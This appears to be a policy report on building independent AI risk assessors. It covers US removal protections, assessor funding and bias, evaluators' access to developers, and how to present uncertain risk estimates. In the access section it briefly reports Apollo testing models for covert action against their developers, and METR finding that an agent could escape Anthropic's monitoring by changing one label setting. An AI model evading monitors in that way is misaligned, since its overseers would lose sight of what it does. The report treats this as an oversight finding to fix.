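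On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss subordinates who exercise it. The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

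Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to use nonpartisan expertise, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the newspaper that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If Metzger is right, the technical staff of a testing centre may be as exposed to presidential control as its director.

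A US assessor that could block a release or fine a developer almost certainly cannot have for-cause protection now, but one that only tested models and published the results might. The majority noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An assessor limited to testing and publishing could reasonably argue that its powers are of the second kind. But the Court did not decide the point, and Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that part of the opinion. If the assessor also needed to compel documents, having the Justice Department go to court for them would probably be safer.

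In the United States, an assessor is therefore likely to lose protection from the president as its findings gain legal force. The best response is to have a protected body assess the risk and an official whom the president can remove decide how to act on it, even though the Red Book warns against splitting these jobs between separate organisations.

Congress could also place the assessor in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove them unilaterally. The FRONTIER Act would require the office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. A legislative assessor could not enforce the law, but it could publish findings that the White House disliked.

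An AI assessor probably can't be modeled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued, according to Ballotpedia. But the Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve may be a special case because it resembles the national banks of the early republic, and an AI assessor has no comparable history.

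In the Cook case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that lifting the injunction would have made for-cause protection little better than employment at will. A law that protects an assessor from dismissal should therefore define the permitted causes and require written charges and a hearing before a dismissal takes effect.

A fixed term makes an early dismissal conspicuous, even if the president can fire the director at any time. Congress could also require the president to give written reasons before a dismissal, though Trump ignored a similar requirement when he fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

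Other countries have more freedom to protect the head of an assessment body from removal. Britain's chief public auditor serves for 10 years and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the head of UK AISI the same protection. Unlike Congress, it could do so even if the institute gained stronger powers.

### Matching the route to the purpose

Most governments will need more than one route. They can begin with a ministerial decision and access agreements, and add a statute once they know which powers the testers lack.

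| Purpose | Best route | Legal effect | Protection to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start testing models within months | Ministerial decision, plus contracts for access | Advice, with a promise from ministers to reply | A fixed deadline for publishing results |
| Give many countries a shared account of the science | International resolution | Advice, with replies from national governments | Fixed terms for members |
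| See evidence that a developer wants to withhold | Statute | Duty on the government to reply | Removal only for cause, where the constitution allows it |
| Assess more developers than public staff can handle | Licence under a statute | Evidence in court; a presumption only after verifiers prove reliable | Listed grounds for withdrawing a licence |
| Investigate an incident within days | Contract signed before anything goes wrong | Advice | The right to publish and to disclose redactions |
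| Let insurers or public buyers rely on findings | Mention in their own rules | Only the use that the rule states | A named authority to decide who qualifies, and an expiry date |
| Stop a dangerous model | Statute that gives an elected government the decision | Trigger for an emergency order | A written answer to every warning |
| Inspect developers in several countries | Treaty | Duty on member states to act | Inspectors whom no single government can dismiss |

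## Protecting independence: payment, appointment and access

An assessor that is legally protected from dismissal can still depend on the developer for its next contract. The best evidence on the effects of that dependence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up a scheme that required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

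Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
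2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was less than proper measurements usually cost.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

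Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them, so an AI assessor without such a regulator would probably have less effect.

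Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where there are few qualified assessors.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say which mattered most. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could have kept the larger fee and continued to invent readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group. A government that copied only the central fund would be adopting a policy the experiment did not test.

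The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the old system was an unfairly bad baseline, since some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement in AI. An evaluator with a reputation to protect is unlikely to invent data on that scale, so a reform would have less to correct. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that the change cost only about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. The regulator added random assignment to its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

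Repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy for AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second AI assessor can try to break the same safeguard, but it cannot remeasure the chance of a catastrophe. To check broad judgements about risk, a regulator would have to rely on indirect methods, such as testing whether the assessor finds deliberately planted faults.

### What payment did to credit ratings

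Most of Gujarat's auditors were small firms little known outside the state. But Standard & Poor's (S&P) was a famous rating agency when it stopped charging investors for its bond ratings in July 1974 and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so its ratings of the same bonds show what would probably have happened to S&P's ratings if S&P had not switched.

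Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

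That last result makes an innocent explanation, such as a general change in S&P's methods, unlikely. The study doesn't establish that the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. The change was small, at a fifth of a category. In AI assessments, a shift of that size would matter most for a system close to the limit, where slightly more lenient judgement could turn a fail into a pass.

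Charging someone other than the company being assessed doesn't necessarily remove bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors leaned towards results that suited those investors. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. An insurer or government department that paid for an AI assessment would also have its own interests.

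The assessor's owners can also influence its findings. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two firms had important investments. The gap grew with the size and length of the investment.

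### Why the developer should not choose

Letting a developer choose its assessor is dangerous even if every assessor is honest. Suppose there are three assessors, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If an administrator assigns one, the system has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all three and publish only a pass, that chance rises to 49%, because the system fails only if all three assessors get it right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

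| Assessors available | Administrator assigns one | Developer needs one pass | Developer needs a pass from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

More competition between assessors makes it easier for developers to shop for a lenient one. Requiring a pass from every assessor would prevent this, but it would also block more safe systems. If each assessor also wrongly failed 20% of safe systems, independently of the others, three assessors would block 49% of them.

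The calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent. If the assessors all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the developer will gain less by shopping around. But a developer that already knows which assessor is the most lenient needs to try only one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, banks shopped around for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, taking a security to another agency if the first refused to give it a top rating.

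The easiest way to stop developers from hiding failed assessments is to make them register each assessment with the regulator before it starts and submit the result, whatever it is. The regulator would then know if a developer had failed two assessments before passing a third. A developer could still go straight to the most lenient assessor, so someone else has to choose the assessor.

### Remedies and their costs

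Under a *pooled levy*, developers pay into a common fund, and an administrator uses it to hire the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version that would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers pay in advance. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. Qualified assessors bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
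3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects inadequate plans. It compares prices only among the rest, and rotates the work or holds a competition between them.
4. The developer can object that an assessor has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it cannot choose the replacement.
5. The fund pays the assessor as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds. The administrator keeps some money in reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original assessor can veto.

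Drawing lots among the assessors with adequate plans, as in Gujarat, would be better because developers would have less reason to lobby the committee. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying assessors more for finding more failures. This sensible rule would still allow a bonus like Gujarat's, which rewarded agreement with an independent check.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, which the paper compares to the fees that big American companies pay their financial auditors. The money is therefore not a serious obstacle. The greater drawbacks are the time it takes to pass a law and the risk of giving so much power to one administrator.

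Koivula and Tlaie's own version is voluntary, which would be quicker to set up but easier for a company to abandon. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

*Regulator-ordered reviews* are simpler to set up. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to have an independent expert, called a "skilled person", review it. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could use the same power when it doubts a developer's report or wants a second opinion after an incident. It should always appoint the expert itself, since otherwise the developer could again choose a lenient reviewer.

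The developer pays the direct cost of such a review, but the regulator needs staff who know when to order one and what to ask. These reviews also tend to come after something has looked wrong, so they cannot replace routine assessments. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat reviews from the common fund's reserve. A small developer could not then object that it cannot afford a review, but careful developers would help pay for reviews of careless ones.

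A *ban on selling advice* stops an assessor from going easy on a developer to protect a more profitable contract. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. AI developers have no such rule. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

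The ban would cost consultancies a lot of business, and some of the largest might choose to keep selling advice instead of doing assessments, which would shrink an already small pool of assessors. Developers would also lose some useful help, though an assessor could still describe a fault and say what evidence would prove the developer had fixed it.

*Cooling-off periods* make an assessor's staff wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest them mainly to protect trade secrets, which requires a ban on joining the company's rivals. A ban on joining the company itself would protect independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. A contract with both bans would keep a specialist out of much of the industry, and good people might refuse the job. The fairest solution is a short cooling-off period, perhaps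 12 months, with the person's salary paid from the levy.

*Disclosure of shareholdings* takes little effort but may not prevent bias. Moody's was a listed company whose large shareholders were publicly known, and its ratings still seem to have favoured their investments. Assessors should therefore also have to exclude people with a financial interest from the work. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody may assess a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. This could exclude many of the best candidates, because former employees of AI companies often own shares that they cannot sell for some time. Until they can sell, they could assess other companies that do not compete directly with the one whose shares they own. The rule should also cover large investors in the assessor itself.

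Forced rotation is less reliable than people usually assume. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but auditors still filed false reports because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. For a frontier developer, a single three-year term seems reasonable.

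### What access assessors get today

Even a financially independent assessor relies on the developer for evidence. Assessors' first visits to developers' offices lasted only days or weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned to host METR and Redwood Research for two days, but extended the visit to six after early drafts of their report left questions open, according to Charnock and colleagues.

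On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. They will see unreleased models, versions saved during training, some of the training data and the company's monitoring systems.

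Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

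These terms are better than those in some earlier contracts. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and most of what an embedded team sees might count as confidential. Even so, the rule on employees gives OpenAI partial control over the source of evidence most awkward for it. thezvi also points out that OpenAI gives each team the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task, which is less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

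### What parity with staff would mean

Employees differ greatly in what they can see, so a promise of "employee-like access" means little unless it specifies which employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access of the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators could then test internal systems directly, interview staff, attend relevant meetings and read incident reports. The developer would have to grant further requests for access unless it gave a specific reason for refusing.

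METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 shows why access matters. Part of the company's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. METR found that an agent could remove that label by changing a single setting, and so escape the monitor. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not have discovered this.

Parity with employees is not enough in some respects, because employees cannot normally publish what they find and may fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may now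 say less in interviews. A law should protect employees who answer an official assessor's questions and let the assessor speak to them without a manager present.

A small team can also have more access than it can use. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's current team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI company. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but six people can answer a few specific questions well. The mandate should match the number of questions to the size of the team.

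Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a developer's systems can change soon after a short visit ends. They suggest that the permanent team's colleagues elsewhere review its findings, since the team may grow too close to its hosts. Unannounced visits would also be useful because they would give the developer less time to tidy up, though it might have to vet the visitors and prepare their equipment in advance.

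### Disputes over access and missing evidence

A developer may have a good reason to refuse an assessor's request for access, as will sometimes happen. But neither side should make the final decision, because the developer could hide a fault by calling it a trade secret, and the assessor has little reason to limit what it asks for. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that licenses assessors check beforehand that the requests in the assessment plan are proportionate. If a dispute arose later, the developer would have to offer an alternative, such as a sample of the data or a supervised viewing, and an independent arbitrator would then make a binding decision.

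The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms. The researchers have to show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose other data instead. An AI arbitrator would also need technical staff, a secure place to inspect the disputed material and a short deadline, perhaps seven days. Without the deadline, a developer could release the model before the dispute was settled.

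Some evidence will still be missing when the report is due, and an assessor that can only pass or fail a system has to guess. Passing the system rewards a developer that hid evidence, but failing it may punish a developer for a gap that nobody could have filled. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding and reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the assessor could not judge.

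The assessor should also explain why the evidence is missing. If the developer withheld it, the regulator should treat the result much like a fail until the evidence arrives. If no reliable test exists, more access won't help, and an elected government has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. An assessor might use this finding to avoid a difficult judgement, so it should have to name the evidence that would change its answer. The fund should pay the assessor in full in either case.

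### Independence from government

Governments can also want a particular answer. A ministry may be promoting its national AI industry, buying models for its armed forces or quarrelling with one of the companies. The troubles of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre show how vulnerable an assessor is to pressure when politicians control its budget, leadership and publications.

A levy protects an assessor from yearly budget cuts but not from all political pressure. Companies fund the US board that oversees financial auditors, for example, but the Securities and Exchange Commission still approves the board's budget. A legislature could reduce this pressure by fixing the levy's rate for five years at a time. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, free of political shifts and civil service salary caps. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits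 engineering degrees. But ABET cannot keep a product off the market, and a private body with that power would need much closer public supervision.

No minister should be able to appoint or dismiss the fund's administrator alone. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board offers a useful model, because it cannot end a board member's contract unless a separate group of trustees agrees. Assigning assessors by lot also protects developers from the government, because a minister who dislikes a company cannot send it the harshest assessor. The assessor should send its findings to the government and the developer together, as under the FRONTIER Act, and publish any request from either to change them.

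### When evaluators and developers think alike

These rules deal with people who know the truth but have a reason not to report it. Gujarat's auditors fabricated readings, and the same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. An AI evaluator who shares the developers' outlook may overlook a danger without meaning to, and changing who pays the evaluator will not correct that.

Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have opinions about AI. They want safeguards like those in forensic science, where well-meaning experts can still see what they expect to see. One is to record the assessment plan before testing begins and justify every later change. Another is to slip simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are real, to see whether they are as careful as they were in their licensing exam.

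Such tests contain only the faults their designers thought of, and the designers may come from the same circle. An assessor should also pay a few outsiders, such as an accident investigator, a hospital safety officer or a known critic of the field, to read the plan before work starts and point out what it leaves out. They will make some poor suggestions and delay the work by a week or two. The assessor can reject their suggestions, but it should publish them with its reasons so readers can judge whether it dismissed something important.

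## Writing the assessment: uncertainty, disagreement and secrecy

An assessor with secure funding and good access still has to write something that an official can use. The evidence about a model might include a test in which novices did well, two experts who disagree and an intelligence report that few people are allowed to read. Assessors often reduce this evidence to a phrase like "very unlikely", which readers interpret very differently.

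### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

The IPCC defines each of seven likelihood terms as a range of percentages. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested four of the terms on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors meant. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

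| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | – | – |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | – | – |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | – | – |

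When the sentence contained no numbers, readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, but the typical reader still put "very unlikely" well above 10%.

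A 2014 study repeated the test in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in every sample. Adding numbers to the sentence raised the share of readers who understood "very unlikely" as the IPCC intended from 16% to 32%. The numbers also made readings more alike across languages, which matters for a body like the UN panel. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

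Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried redefining probability terms to match ordinary usage. At least 40% of British and Australian readings fitted the new definitions, against about 26% for the IPCC's. But in one version "very likely" starts at 65%, so an author who is 95% sure has no term for that level of confidence. Ho and colleagues found that American and British intelligence bodies define every phrase on their scales differently. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% to the US National Intelligence Council and 15% to 20% to Britain's Defence Intelligence. An AI assessor that drew on both countries' intelligence could easily copy the word without noticing the difference.

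Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) report that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the terms. But delegates who misread a term wouldn't know to object to it.

Misreading at the low end of the scale is the bigger problem for AI, because most of the catastrophes being assessed are improbable. If an assessor calls a mass-casualty attack "very unlikely" and means 1 in 20, half its readers may think it means 1 in 3 or higher. The IPCC's lowest term is also too broad, since it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. An AI assessor should include a number whenever it states a likelihood, and use fractions like "1 in 1,000" for small risks.

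Numbers don't help if readers disagree about the event. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, which could mean several things, and "loss of control" of an AI system is at least as vague. They recommend defining the event precisely, stating why the estimate is uncertain, and narrowing the range when the evidence allows. A finding written this way might read as follows (the figures are invented):

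> Releasing version 3 with its planned safeguards would raise the chance of a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage within 12 months by 1 to 4 percentage points. The range is wide mainly because we do not know how many criminal groups would use the model. Two of our nine assessors put the increase below 1 point, for reasons given in Annex B. A test of the model against a defended network would narrow the range most.

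### Disagreement among the experts

A *consensus text* contains only what every author accepts. It has great weight when the authors come from rival countries, but readers cannot tell whether they agreed easily or settled on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, but its preliminary report does not show which points, if any, some members reject.

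*Recorded dissent*, which the *International AI Safety Report* allows, shows who disagrees and why. It suits disputes about how to interpret a test, where the reasons matter more than the number of people on each side. But one persistent objector can make the field look evenly divided, so the assessor should also state how many people held each view.

A *published spread*, which lists every estimate, shows the size of a disagreement better than prose can, but readers cannot judge which estimates to trust without reasons. An official assessment of a frontier model needs a spread and short written reasons, and should use consensus wording only for undisputed facts.

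Officials often want one number anyway. Suppose five experts put the chance of a particular disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The *mean* is 13.2%. The *median*, or middle estimate, is 5%. For the *geometric mean of odds*, each probability p first becomes odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes about 0.11. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.036, which converts back to a probability of about 3.5%.

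| Summary | Result | What the minister hears | If the top estimate rises to 90% | If the bottom estimate falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | About 1 in 8 | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 1 in 20 | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | About 1 in 29 | 5.3% | 1.4% |

If the law restricts any model with a risk above 10%, the minister has to act if the assessment reports the mean, but not if it reports either of the other two figures. Whoever picks the formula could therefore decide whether the model is restricted.

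The mean makes sense if the minister thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because expected harm is then proportional to the mean. But one expert's estimate makes up three-quarters of the total. The median ignores how far the extreme estimates are from the rest, which makes it hard to manipulate but also hides a well-founded alarm. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of their odds. It is very sensitive to estimates near zero, so one expert moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 more than halves the result.

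The assessor should choose the formula for combining estimates before it collects any, and publish all five numbers beside the result. For a risk that could kill many people, the mean is probably the best default, because ignoring a correct warning would do more harm than investigating a mistaken one. But that is a value judgement, so it belongs in the mandate.

None of these formulas shows how much the experts know. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star and as many as four could, while the best guess from the visible sides is one in three. An expert's "25%" is similarly ambiguous. It might rest on a full set of evidence that points one way a quarter of the time, or on almost no evidence.

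Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to ask and the answers would be useful, but the mathematics for combining the answers is less ready for official use. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Their combined degree of belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on the method and on whether the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance or as confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

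Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first. In that case the assessor should report the ranking prominently, since the minister can act on it without knowing which damage estimate is right.

### Whether to publish a probability of catastrophe

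The best current source of expert forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, which ended on 10 June, on the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts that chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which is in dispute.

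Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the probability of a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave a much lower 35%.

These medians hide much larger differences between individuals and groups. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions that divided them, but neither moved much. They expected that answering one of the most important questions that could be settled by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, so an assessor that waits for these groups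 to agree could wait decades.

Risk estimates depend as much on how terms are defined as on what experts believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas the panel's threshold is over 800 million deaths. A minister could therefore accurately be told that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, or below 1 in 1,000.

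Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on such figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- From past cases, as a car insurer does. Human extinction by AI has no past cases, and they think the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are too remote.
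- From a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted many small impacts. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.
- From personal judgement, backed by a good record. But a record on ordinary events reveals little about skill with very rare ones.

They illustrate the last point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts. Someone who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could therefore still score very well.

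Their conclusion rests partly on legitimacy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor one. They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident. The delay is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 2% (1 ÷ (100 × 0.5)). A minister who refuses the delay is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not anyone writes a number down. Writing it down at least lets other people challenge it. One reader of the essay added that uncertainty also means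 the risk could be high, so policies should work out well in that case too.

This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't improve the estimates. By its logic, the minister needs to know whether the risk is above or below 2%, and perhaps nobody can tell. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a weakness, because they set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. A campaigner may take that position, but an official assessor that did so would build a policy preference into its risk estimate.

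An official body should therefore not issue a single probability of global catastrophe as its own finding. The figure would carry the institution's authority with very little evidence behind it, and readers would disagree about what it meant. For example, Lina Khan, as head of the US competition agency, put the chance of AI doom at 15% and considered that optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller.

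The body can still publish the spread of outside experts' estimates in an annex that labels them as opinion and prints the exact question the experts were asked. It needs to word the results carefully. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised one of the panel's early results after critics found an error in how it had presented answers to a survey question.

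Narrower forecasts belong in the main text. Reported US cybercrime losses reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert on the panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These estimates build on years of data, and anyone can check their accuracy afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, and Narayanan co-wrote the panel paper.

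### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel's June survey also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but a report based on the survey would have looked out of date before publication.

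The evidence dilemma is the more serious timing problem, because the clearest proof of a danger may be the disaster itself. The assessor cannot remove this dilemma, but it can shorten the time between new evidence and a new finding.

*Interim updates*, which both international panels now publish, do part of this. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update, rather than the calendar alone. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. To notice them, an assessor should list the assumptions behind each estimate, such as how much skill an attacker needs, with the evidence for each. When an incident report contradicts an assumption, the assessor knows which findings to reopen. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, because an assessor under political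 pressure might decide that nothing had changed.

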